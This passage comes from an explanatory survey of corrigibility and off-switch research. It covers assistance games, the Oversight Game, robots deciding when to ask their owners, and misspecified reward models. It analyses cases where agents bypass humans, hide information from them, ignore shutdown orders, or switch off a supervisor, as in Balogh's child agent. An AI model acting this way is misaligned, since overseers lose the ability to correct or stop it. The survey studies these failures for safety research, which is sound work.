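One remedy is to let the robot tell the human what it knows. In the original file example, it only needs to send one of two messages, "old-style" or "new-style". The human can then permit exactly the two good combinations, which raises the expected payoff from 7/4 to 2, and the robot does best by always asking. If the human instead tells the robot which system she has, the payoff is also 2, but the robot never needs to ask. Garber and colleagues prove that both results hold in general, provided the sender has enough messages to describe everything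 it has seen. A designer who wants the human to make the decisions should therefore focus on what the robot can report to her.

Partial communication is less predictable. Suppose there are three kinds of code and four kinds of computer, with all twelve combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
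| Computer 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the robot always asks, and the human permits the code only on computer 4. The expected payoff is 2.5. If the robot can send one of two messages, its best use of them is to distinguish A from B, since confusing those two is so costly. It then has no message left for C. If it asked about C under the message for B, she would permit it on computers 2 and 4, for a total of 9. Running C unasked brings 9.5, so the robot does that. The payoff rises to about 3.3, and the robot asks less than it did when it couldn't say anything. With a third message, it always asks again, and the payoff is about 3.5. (The table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues in which the figure corresponding to +1.5 is +1. With +1, asking about C does exactly as well as running it.)

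They also show that taking a message away from the *human* can make the robot ask less. In their example, the human can see four things and the robot can see five. Running the code at the wrong time loses 30, and running it at the right time gains 1 or 10.

| | She can't send a message | She can send one of two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 20% of the time | 40% |
| Robot runs the code unasked | never | 20% |
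| Robot shuts itself off | 80% | 40% |
| Expected payoff | 1 | 1.3 |

Without her message, the robot asks less, but it never acts without her permission, because it shuts itself off whenever it doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues measure deference by how often the robot asks, so they count this as less deference. Someone who worries mainly about robots acting without permission would count it as more deference. In the file and bug-fixing examples, by contrast, the robot acts without permission more often whenever it asks less.

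### A human who takes questions at face value

So far, the human has worked out her best response together with the robot's plan, which is a demanding assumption. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of plans is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. They prove this by showing that the game can encode the well-known hard problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

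They therefore also consider a human who ignores the fact that the robot chose to ask. She permits the action if it is good on average given what she herself sees. Her plan and the robot's best response to it are both easy to compute. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about what others would do.

The robot still bypasses this human in the file, three-version and bug-fixing examples, because she gives the same answers whether or not she thinks about why it asked. So the drop in deference doesn't depend on her inferring anything from the robot's questions.

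One result changes. Better information can lower the payoff when the human takes questions at face value. Suppose she is equally likely to be in any of three situations, and the code is equally likely to be either of two types.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can recognise only situation 3, she refuses there and permits the code in the other two, where it is worth +0.25 on average. The robot asks about type A and shuts itself off if the code is type B, and the expected payoff is 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she also refuses in situation 2, where the average is −0.5. The robot then asks about both types, but the expected payoff falls to 1/3 because she turns down the +2. She would have said yes if she had realised that the robot could ask only about type A. In this example,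 better information leaves her worse off even though the robot defers to her more.

This gives a well-meaning robot a reason to show her less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study that possibility in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In one of their examples, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but can't tell her, so it hides the rest. She then picks a version that works from the shorter list. If she knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one; otherwise, she just sees fewer options.

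An assistant may also hide details from someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a noisily rational human with β = 1 has to choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If the assistant gives her a short summary, she learns which setting is better but not by how much, so she treats the better one as worth 4. She picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. If the assistant gives her the full manual, she also learns the exact value. When that value is 1, she picks the better setting 73% of the time, which lowers her overall average to 3.86.

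Emmons and colleagues prove that if the robot can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, it never has to hide anything to pass on what it knows. They still expect such hiding to arise in practice, because messages take time to read and people and AI systems will sometimes misunderstand each other. Hiding information also makes deference harder to measure, because a robot that chooses what the human sees could ask her about every action and still largely determine her answers.

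### Is less deference a loss?

In the file example, the human's expected payoff is 0.75 higher when the robot runs old-style code without asking than when it always asks. If the payoff captures everything that is good for her, she seems to have no reason to object.

Garber and colleagues answer that designers should understand what leads a robot to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. They add that the payoff may only be the function that best fits the human's behaviour. Mathematical payoff functions can't express every human preference, so a robot that maximises such a function may still leave the human worse off by her own standards.

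The second answer is stronger, but it doesn't show that asking would help. In the file example, always asking and the best plan lead to different results in only one of the four combinations, old-style code on the old system, where the robot runs the code for +3 and she would have refused it. Suppose the +3 leaves out something she cares about, such as a backup that the code also deletes, and the true value is −10. The robot's plan is then worth −1.5 on average, while always asking is still worth 1. But asking would have saved the backup only by luck, because her only reason for refusing would have been fear that the code was new-style.

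A human with an off switch is a dependable safeguard against a wrong payoff only if she judges by something better than that payoff. This game assumes that she and the robot use the same payoff. It can therefore show how much payoff is lost by making a robot always ask (0.75 in this example), but not how much protection that provides. A designer who still wants the protection can rank accepting shutdown above all the robot's other goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that ranked goals lead to compliance in an adapted version of this game. Improving what the robot can tell her may sacrifice less payoff, since a single message reduces the loss in the file example to zero.

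### How common such cases are

Garber and colleagues note that their game keeps several simplifications of the original, such as letting the robot ask the human without penalty and including only one decision. The results also describe the best possible pair of plans for the robot and the human, so a robot whose training doesn't find that pair may behave differently. Garber and colleagues leave open whether the examples behind their more surprising results would arise often in the real world.

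The basic result, that a robot may bypass a rational human, probably doesn't require unusual circumstances. Always asking is best only if one set of the human's answers works well enough whatever the robot has found out. This becomes less likely the more the robot can discover that the human can't. The reversals, where better information leads to less asking, require a more specific pattern of payoffs. They hold over a fair range of numbers, but that doesn't show how often real decisions have this pattern.

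Such gaps in knowledge are already common in software. Tong describes a coding agent that has read a company's code and works for a chief executive who can't program. The agent finds that a change it is about to make will cause occasional login failures when many people use the system at once. A real agent could write her an explanation, so communication is limited mainly by how much of the explanation she can follow and check, rather than by the number of messages the agent can send.

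## Adding a price for asking and many decisions in a row

Answering a robot's questions takes time, and a robot that works all day may have hundreds of them. In most of the models so far, the robot could ask without penalty and had only one decision to make. A penalty for asking can make the robot stop deferring to the human, even if the human never makes a mistake.

### When each question has a price

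Suppose each question reduces the outcome's value to the human by c. The robot then defers only if the incentive to defer, Δ, is at least c.

If the human is rational and the robot has some doubt, Δ is positive, so asking is always worthwhile when it is free. But Δ can be very small. It was about 0.004 for the robot with a normal belief of mean μ = 1 and spread σ = 0.5. A price of 0.01, a hundredth of what this robot expects the action to be worth, is enough to make it act without asking her. The table gives the point where this happens for three prices, again with μ = 1 and a rational human.

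| Price of asking | The robot stops asking when σ falls below | Its confidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 83% |

Here, a price of 0.1 for asking has about the same effect as human noise of τ = 1 when asking is free. Both end deference near σ = 1.07.

Unlike human error, a fixed price matters less as the stakes rise. If every gain and loss becomes ten times larger, a human's error rate matters exactly as much as before, because the threshold depends only on the ratio G/L. But Δ grows tenfold, so the price is less likely to outweigh it. At a price of 0.4, the robot that is 99% sure about the pear tree (Δ = 0.3) fells it without asking. With ten times as much at stake, Δ would be 3 and the robot would ask. A price therefore mostly removes questions about small matters, which is what a busy owner would want.

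This is only true if the robot is calibrated. When it can ask a rational human for free, overconfidence does little harm, because a robot that is 99% sure still asks. Suppose pruning is worth +10 or −10, the price is 0.5, and the robot is 99% sure but right only 80% of the time. It calculates a Δ of 0.1 and prunes without asking. The true Δ is 2, so not asking leaves the owner 1.5 worse off on average.

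Freedman and Gleave (2022) argue in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that deference in assistance games (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) is fragile because the robot places no value on the human's control itself. It stops deferring once her knowledge is worth less than the price of asking.

If the robot keeps learning, a price for asking also hastens the problem of fully updated deference, raised in a comment under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. When asking is free, the earlier robot whose best guess stayed at +1 as it learned never stops deferring to a rational human. At a price of 0.01 it stops at the 27th observation, and at 0.1 at the eighth.

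### The price of a message in the risotto game

Benavoli and colleagues add a price for each message to their risotto game, in which a cook sends comparisons to a robot. The cook has already paid for the comparisons when the robot chooses what to do, so the only price that affects its choice is that of the extra message needed if it defers the decision.

Without a penalty for asking, a robot that is certain of a rational cook's taste does equally well by deferring or by taking its best alternative. Any penalty makes deferring worse, so the robot never defers, even though the cook never errs.

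A robot with some doubt asks only if Δ is greater than the price. If the cook in the earlier example is rational, Δ is about 0.35 when the recipes are very different and 0.03 when they differ only by a spoonful of butter. At a price of 0.1, the robot asks before switching to a very different recipe but changes the butter without asking.

This price is hard to set sensibly because comparisons don't give utility an absolute scale. Benavoli and colleagues make the price a fraction of the expected size of the current recipe's utility, so whether the robot asks depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. If the fraction is 5% and the robot estimates the recipe's utility at 2, with a spread of 1, the price is about 0.1. Adding 10 to the utility of every recipe changes neither the cook's preferences nor Δ, but it raises the price to 0.6, and the robot stops asking about either recipe.

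They advise a human who values the off switch not to penalise messages. A designer can leave her time out of the robot's payoff, though it still matters to her, and the robot then asks too often. If the robot is calibrated and 99% sure about the roses, a question gains the owner 0.1 but takes time worth 0.5 to her, a net loss of 0.4. If the robot is overconfident and right only 80% of the time, the question leaves her 1.5 better off. Leaving out her time is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 21% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way.

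### Not asking is different from disobeying

Suppose the rose robot is 90% sure that pruning is good, its owner is rational, and asking her lowers the payoff by 2. Since Δ is only 1, the robot prunes without asking. If she notices and tells it to stop, it learns that pruning is bad and obeys.

If asking the human carries no penalty, a robot that would rather act than let her decide whether to switch it off would also disobey her order to shut down. With a penalty, the robot may prefer to act without asking but still obey an order she has already given, because obeying it adds no further penalty.

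In the off-switch game, the robot can't act while leaving the switch working, so the game doesn't distinguish acting without asking from disabling the switch. If the owner can watch for free and interrupt in time, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 to her and disabling it is worth 8. A price on questions gives the robot no reason to disable the switch unless keeping the switch working also has a price, for instance because the robot has to wait for her. A price on questions alone therefore doesn't justify Benavoli and colleagues' interpretation of not deferring as disabling the switch.

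An answer may also be useful more than once. If the robot prunes the roses every month and the owner's answer holds for all of them, asking gains 1 each month and loses 2 once, so asking is worthwhile if the robot expects to prune more than twice. Once it has asked, it has no reason to ask about the roses again. If each decision is different, however, the robot needs a general policy for when to ask.

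### Playing, asking, trusting and overseeing

*The Oversight Game* models a long series of different decisions. At each step, an existing AI, which is not retrained, proposes an action. An added decision layer either *plays*, which carries out the proposal, or *asks*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

Oversight happens only if the AI asks and the human chooses to oversee. Oversight can mean approving the AI's proposal, replacing it with another action or shutting the system down for good. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead, so the human can't stop an AI that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the AI's reasons for asking.

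The off-switch game is a special case of the Oversight Game with one decision, a human who always oversees, and oversight that either permits the action or ends in shutdown. But the AI in the Oversight Game defers for a different reason. It asks in situations where it has learned during training that asking increases its reward, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants.

Oversight requires both players to cooperate. In one of the paper's tasks, an assistant decides which party guests may open a smart lock. Acting alone has an 80% chance of causing a loss of 40, while asking and overseeing each add a loss of 3. If both players share these losses and we ignore later steps, the expected results are as follows.

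| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

The human and the AI do best, at −6, when the AI asks and the human oversees. Doing neither gives −32 but is also stable, because if only one of them switched, they would lose another 3 for no benefit. Both pairs of choices are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone.

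Overman and Bayati rely on a theorem that two players who learn separately in a game of this kind approach a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. In this example, the AI gains from asking when it expects the human to oversee more than about 9% of the time, so an AI whose overseer has stopped paying attention could learn not to ask.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes a *shared potential*, a single score that changes by the same amount as either player's expected reward when only that player changes its policy. Each player's expected reward is therefore the score plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy.

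It also assumes that asking is a burden, meaning that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

Under these two assumptions, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose. Suppose the AI gains 2, which means the shared score has risen by 2. If not being asked also raises the human's remainder by 0.5, she gains 2.5. If not being asked lowered her remainder by 3, she would lose 1, but the assumptions rule this out.

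If the players have identical rewards, the result is obvious, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also give an example with different rewards, in which oversight always means shutdown, but they assume that the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. Suppose the action is worth 4 to the AI and 6 to the human. If asked, she would shut the system down half the time, and being asked lowers her payoff by 1. By playing instead of asking, the AI gains 2 and she gains 4. But if the action is worth −6 to her, the AI still gains 2 while she loses 2. The assumption excludes this case, where a safety guarantee is most useful.

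An approximate version allows each player's reward to differ from a common part by up to κ per step. If the AI gains by playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward's value. This limit is large when γ is close to 1, meaning the players value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. For example, it is 200 when κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

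In the second theorem, both players share the same reward, which consists only of penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. A human has to list the unsafe actions in advance. The theorem states that if a pair of policies has the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing among all pairs that never lead to an unsafe action, neither player can lower that penalty alone without allowing an unsafe action. Such a pair is a good target for a designer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

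To make training prefer safe policies, the designer can set a large penalty λ for unsafe actions. According to the paper, λ is large enough if

λ > (price of asking + price of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is the smallest chance of an unsafe action under any policy that isn't completely safe. With prices of 0.1 each, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, λ must exceed 40. But the proof counts an unsafe action in full whenever it happens, although the game discounts later rewards. An accident 100 steps ahead counts for only 37% of its penalty, so λ would have to be about 2.7 times as large to have the same effect.

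A further theorem limits the loss on the original task. If each correction loses at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). When oversight shuts the system down instead of correcting it, this bound holds only if stopping was nearly as good as continuing.

### Asking for help near lava

The first experiment uses a simulated agent that learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava on the paths in three places. Without oversight, the agent walks through all three. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know where the agent is going, so oversight replaces the proposed move with a random safe one.

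The penalty is 50 for entering lava, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 for every step. The two decision policies are trained separately, each to increase the shared reward. At first, both intervened in about half of the steps. The rate of unsafe moves started at about 15% and fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, both intervened in 28.2% of steps, and the agent still reached its goal.

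With these penalties, the agent loses little by being cautious. A question that the human answers reduces its reward by 0.2 in total, so asking is worthwhile if it removes a 0.4% risk of lava. Oversight also never fails, since it always substitutes a safe move. Nobody can shut the agent down in this experiment, so the experiment tests only whether the agent learns to ask for correction.

In a second version, asking lowers the AI's reward by 0.05 and overseeing lowers the human's by 0.5, and neither penalty affects the other player. The AI asks in about 40% of steps and the human oversees in about 32%, again with no unsafe moves. The approximate theorem applies with κ = 0.5. If γ is 0.99, as in the agent's original training, the theorem guarantees only that the human loses no more than 200, which is four times the penalty for entering lava, so it does little to explain the good result.

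### Two language models learn when to ask

The second experiment uses 144 tasks in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services, and the instructions leave something out. In the smart-lock task, the user asks the assistant to let party guests in from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when their access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each task into a short series of steps with probabilities and rewards.

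Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the human. They ran the training ten times on 114 tasks and tested the models on the other 30.

| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
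| "Human" oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Average reward on test tasks | about −20 | +8.4 |

Most of the change was at safe steps, where the models learned to stop asking and checking needlessly. They were already cautious at risky steps, partly because their instructions told the AI to ask, and the "human" to oversee, when an action was risky or unclear. The results at safe steps varied, and one run ended with the AI asking at 19.3% of them.

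The paper compares this selective policy with two simpler ones by calculating their expected rewards in the smart-lock task. They were not run as separate experiments.

| Policy in the smart-lock task | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Ask at every step | −18 |
| Ask only at the two risky steps | about +11 |

The paper gives +21 for the last policy, but this appears to leave out the price for asking. Subtracting 6 for each overseen question, as the paper does for the policy of asking at every step, gives between 10.5 and 12.6, depending on how the task ends. The three policies stay in the same order.

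That order depends on the chosen rewards. Each of the two possible mistakes loses 40 points and is at least 75% likely if the AI acts alone. If each lost 10 instead, never asking would be worth 14.5 and would be the best of the three. The rewards also favour stopping when necessary, since halting a risky task earns 3 to 9 points, depending on the task, while shutdown in the off-switch game is worth 0.

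The experiment shows that two separately trained models can learn to coordinate their caution without exchanging messages. It is weaker evidence about people, because both players started as the same model with similar instructions and a checked action was always safe. A tired person who approves everything would give the AI much less reason to ask.

Training a robot to refuse dangerous instructions is a different task from training it to stop. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a simulated robot can carry out a command, refuse it, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. The commands are safe tasks or risky ones, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy, and none are orders to stop. The reward includes a bonus for refusing a risky command but has no term for accepting shutdown, so a robot could do well on this benchmark and still ignore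 its off switch.

### An agent that can switch off its supervisor

The players in the Oversight Game's main experiments share one reward, whereas Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulates an agent with its own reward. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares for people. Balogh studies an earlier stage, in which the AI is the child and a supervising network, the "mother", teaches it to care about others.

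At each step without a pending request, there is a 50% chance that someone asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. It earns R for bringing the water and r for each step it spends on its own task. If it proposes something harmful, such as letting the request run out, the mother stops it and carries out the right action herself, and the child earns nothing more.

Suppose the child can use one step to switch the mother off, and can then work on its own task without interruption. The important choice comes when a request is about to run out. The child can either bring the water and leave the mother on, or switch her off.

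Let r be 1 and let rewards shrink by 5% with each step of delay. Switching the mother off is then worth 19, the value of earning 1 at every step from the next one on. If bringing water also earns 1, the child can earn 1 at every step including this one, so keeping her is worth 20. If bringing water earns only 0.5, keeping her is worth about 17.3, so the child does better by switching her off.

With p for the chance of a request and γ for the discount factor, the two choices are equally good when

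R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

which is about 0.82 for p = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. Above this ratio the child keeps the mother, and below it the child switches her off.

Balogh tested this with R = 3 and r = 6, a ratio of 0.5. In all five runs of each version where the mother stopped the child, the child often switched her off. In the versions where she corrected its mistakes and let it carry on, the probability of switching her off was close to zero. The child had little reason to remove her in those versions because she did the work for it, but it hadn't learned to care.

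The child maximises its own reward, and doubt about what people want plays no part in this result. Balogh's measure of harm covers the people who need water but not the mother. The outcome therefore depends on the chosen rewards, as it did for the coffee robot at the start. A designer could add a penalty for switching the mother off, but it would have to grow with the other rewards. With R = 3 and r = 6, the penalty would have to be at least about 10.4, and if both rewards doubled, at least about 20.7.

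## Testing what happens when the robot's model is wrong

Balogh's child agent switched its supervisor off because it had a goal of its own. A robot that tries to serve its owner can also go wrong if its model of her or of the world is *misspecified*, meaning that it leaves out or distorts something true. Some of the earlier robots were overconfident, but in most of the examples the truth was among the possibilities the robot considered.

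Misspecification matters especially for shutdown because people seldom need to stop a robot that is working properly. Carey writes that the purpose of a shutdown button is to work "in the event that all other assurances failed". Suppose 1% of robots have a fault. On a given day, the owner of a working robot has a 2% chance of ordering it to stop, and the owner of a faulty one has a 90% chance. Then about 31% of the robots that receive a stop order are faulty. A theorem that assumes a correct model applies to 99% of these robots but only 69% of the stop orders.

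### Features missing from the robot's list

In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, a robot infers from its owner's orders how much weight she gives to each feature of an action. They also tested robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list. They still did better for the owner than a robot that always obeys, and eventually gained as much as possible, because they learned that the extra features had no weight. Robots that lacked features she cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeys.

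A smaller calculation shows how much a missing feature matters. Every day, a robot does one of two jobs, which differ in ten features that vary independently and matter equally to its owner. She orders the better job 90% of the time. The robot has learned how much each feature on its list matters to her. If choosing at random is worth 0 and always doing the better job is worth 10, always following her orders is worth 9.5.

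| Features the robot lacks | How often its own choice is the better job | Obedience | Autonomy advantage, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 86% | about 0 |
| 2 | 85% | 82% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 75% | 73% | −2.4 |

If the robot's model leaves out one of ten features, the robot's independence no longer has any benefit. If it leaves out two, the robot disobeys 18% of orders, although only 10% are mistakes. The robot can't detect this from its own figures, because it attributes every order it can't explain to the human's carelessness.

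Extra features increase obedience because they make it easier for the robot to find a reason for its owner's orders. If each order is a choice between two jobs, a robot with ten features can find weights that fit any ten orders, even random ones. A maximum-likelihood robot with ten features will therefore obey the first ten orders, and one with twenty features will obey the first twenty.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features, but this only helps if the extra features include the one that would otherwise be missing. For example, a designer could add a hundred measurements of the pear tree and still leave out the fact that the owner's father planted it.

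In the table, the missing features vary independently of the others. When a missing feature is correlated with one the robot has, the robot can learn something false. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from her. The robot has no feature for the arm's distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move the arm closer to the table. The paper proposes that the robot learn less from a correction that would be a poor way of achieving any of the goals it considers possible. In a study where people corrected a real arm, this reduced the unintended learning.

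### A wrong model of the human

A robot can have the right features and still misjudge how often its owner makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that this doesn't change what a maximum-likelihood robot does, as long as the owner is noisily rational. The probability of each order depends only on her weights divided by β, the measure of her noise. If β is really 2 and the robot assumes 1, all its estimated weights are half as large as they would be with the correct β. Weights of 6 and 4 become 3 and 2, so the same action is still best.

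The optimal Bayesian robot doesn't have this protection, because it weighs her orders against its starting belief. Earlier, the rose robot obeyed a stop order from an owner it considered right 95% of the time and overrode one it considered right 80% of the time. If it assumes 80% and the truth is 95%, it disobeys and loses her 0.5 per decision on average. If it assumes 95% and the truth is 80%, it obeys and loses her 1 on average. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases.

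Milli and colleagues add that people are not actually noisily rational. Suppose the owner who wants either the flowers weeded or the vegetables watered orders the right job only 49% of the time, because she tends to name whichever she can see from the window. A robot that assumes she is right 51% of the time is off by only two percentage points, but after enough orders it will become almost certain that she wants the wrong job. It will then earn nothing, while obeying her would earn 4.9 a day. If she were right 80% of the time, however, a robot that assumed 51% or 99% would still learn the right job.

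The size of an error in the human model doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will cause. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* examines how accurate these models need to be. It notes that inferring what people want from their behaviour would seem hopeless if small errors could be catastrophic, because no model of people will ever be perfect.

The robot may also misunderstand what an order means. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds in which a robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot concludes only that this action is bad, so it stays on and proposes the other in the next round. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also say "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot off. They point out that the unfixed robot's failure is fairly mild, because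 it doesn't do what she has just rejected. That is true if she objected to the proposal, but not if she wants the robot off because she noticed smoke coming from it, a reason its model doesn't include.

### Checking the model against ten orders

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a maximum-likelihood robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. If the robot has the right features, the action should nearly always pass this check. If the check fails noticeably often, the robot concludes that its list of features is wrong and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to follow its own estimate.

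Suppose the only feature in the robot's model is how much light an action lets in, and the owner orders it to thin the pear tree instead of felling it or leaving it alone. As with the middle action in the earlier example, no weight on light makes thinning the best action, so she must care about something else or have made a mistake.

In the simulations, robots that used this check did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing. The check relies on the maximum-likelihood robot obeying the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for the optimal Bayesian robot.

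The check can miss a missing feature when the robot has few actions to choose from. If ten actions have nine features with random values, each action is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks one feature out of ten always passes. With only two actions, a single feature can explain any order, provided the actions differ in it. "Carry on or shut down" is a choice between two actions, so even ten such orders would reveal nothing wrong with the robot's model.

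*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops a more general check. It starts from the problem that tracking uncertainty doesn't help when every hypothesis is wrong, because the robot only estimates which of them is correct. The paper's robot also estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person did, and gives less weight to input that it explains badly. This is sensible for learning, and the method worked on a robot arm. As a rule for shutdown it would be dangerous, because a faulty robot might find "stop" hard to explain and carry on, whereas Milli's robot obeys when it has the same doubt.

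Carey shows how a different kind of error gets past the ten-order check. Suppose the owner can order light pruning, which is good for the roses, or cutting them to the ground, which kills them. The robot's software labels both actions "trim", and whenever the robot decides to trim, it cuts the roses to the ground. The owner orders light pruning ten times. The robot records ten orders to trim and can explain all ten, so it begins to act on its own judgement. If shutting down is the good action, and the software gives it the same label as a harmful one, the robot can pass the check and then ignore shutdown orders for ever.

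### A sign error in the reward

In Carey's main example, a robot reasons correctly from a reward that may contain a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe job, worth 1 to the human, and a bold one, which is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. The robot doesn't consider that its reward might contain this error.

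| | Working robot (90%) | Faulty robot (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold job is worth +2 (50%) | does the bold job: +2 | does the bold job: +2 |
| Bold job is worth −50 (50%) | does the safe job: +1 | does the bold job: −50 |

The faulty robot estimates that the bold job is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it does the bold job whatever the human orders. She has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of losing 50, which adds −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other outcomes can't make up for this, as none is worth more than 2. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the total is −1.05, so she would be better off without the robot. With these payoffs, a 6% chance of a sign error is enough to make her worse off with the robot than without it.

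Suppose she can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the bold job but before it does any harm. This changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to comply. By the robot's own estimates, continuing is always better than stopping, so it treats her order as a mistake. It behaves like the robot in the off-switch game when that robot has no uncertainty, even though the human in Carey's game makes almost no mistakes.

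If the programmers hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe job every time and shut the robot down if it starts the bold one. That gives her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the bold job when it is good and using the button only to prevent a disaster. The button is then worth 2.5 to her, which is the expected loss it prevents.

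The benefit disappears if the robot can reach the bold job by a route with no button on it. The faulty robot knows that people occasionally press buttons by mistake, so it slightly prefers the route without one and takes it, and the value of the game falls back below zero. Carey also tries different ways of compensating the robot for shutting down, but none works reliably.

One reply is that the robot should allow for errors in its own reward. Suppose the faulty robot assigns a 10% chance to the sign being wrong and believes that the human says stop by mistake 0.5% of the time. Once she says stop, the probability that it is heading for a disaster rises from 5% to 91%, and carrying on has an expected utility of about −43. The robot therefore stops, as it would with any initial doubt about the sign above roughly 0.6%.

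So the robot needs very little doubt, but it must be about the right thing. Carey notes that the same trouble can arise if the robot starts with a faulty belief or discounts the future wrongly. To be safe in this way, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values isn't feasible, so programmers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors of their own.

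Some guarantees allow for errors in the robot's utilities. For the ranked-goal design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the limit on violations grows in proportion to the largest gap between the intended and the programmed utility. That limit is useful when the gap is small, but in Carey's game one wrong character produces a gap of 104.

### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that even an uncertain robot may not defer, because it may not value learning and may not be certain to learn what the human actually prefers. The case-by-case proof of the rational-human theorem assumes that the human is always right, that the human's answer takes effect, and that the robot prefers more utility to less.

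#### A robot that doesn't value learning

A robot might not maximise expected utility. Neth mentions rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as risk-weighted utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends. Designers might choose such a rule because many people are cautious in this way, but an agent that follows it sometimes prefers to avoid free information.

One version of the rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. For the rose robot, which is 90% sure that pruning is worth +10 rather than −10, acting at once scores −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. Deferring to a rational owner scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the robot still defers. It would do so under any sensible attitude to risk, because deferring is never worse in any single case.

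The result is different if the owner is right only 85% of the time.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prune without hearing her | 8 | 6.2 |
| Hear her, then choose | 8 | 5.6 |
| Prune after she has said stop | +2.3, so it overrides | −2.5, so it obeys |

Because the risk-weighted robot would obey an order to stop, it would rather not receive one, and it would disable the switch before the human spoke if it could. This is a problem for a designer who chose the cautious rule for safety, since the rule makes the robot more obedient after an order but also more inclined to prevent the order. One of Neth's referees suggested not building such agents. Neth agrees that this is reasonable, but thinks people would lose something if AI systems couldn't share their attitude to risk.

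A robot that does maximise expected utility may doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Suppose the owner is rational, but the rose robot has a probability x of drawing the opposite conclusion from her answer and acting on it. Listening is then worth 9 − 10x and acting at once is worth 8, so the robot refuses to listen if x is above 10%, the same threshold as for her mistakes. The two kinds of error combine. If she is right 95% of the time and the robot understands her correctly 95% of the time, the result is right about 90.5% of the time, just above the 90% needed for the robot to ask.

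Neth adds that even approximate updating can be too hard to compute. But these results concern the hardest cases in large networks of beliefs, and the robot in the off-switch game only has to process a single yes or no. The best reply is still to use the switch that cuts the power, because it removes the robot's share of the error and leaves only the human's.

#### A robot that can't be sure what she prefers

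Automatic shutdown doesn't help with Neth's other objection, that the human's answer may not reflect her preferences. Like the hotel example, this objection drops the theorem's premise that the human is rational, so it limits where the theorem applies but doesn't contradict it.

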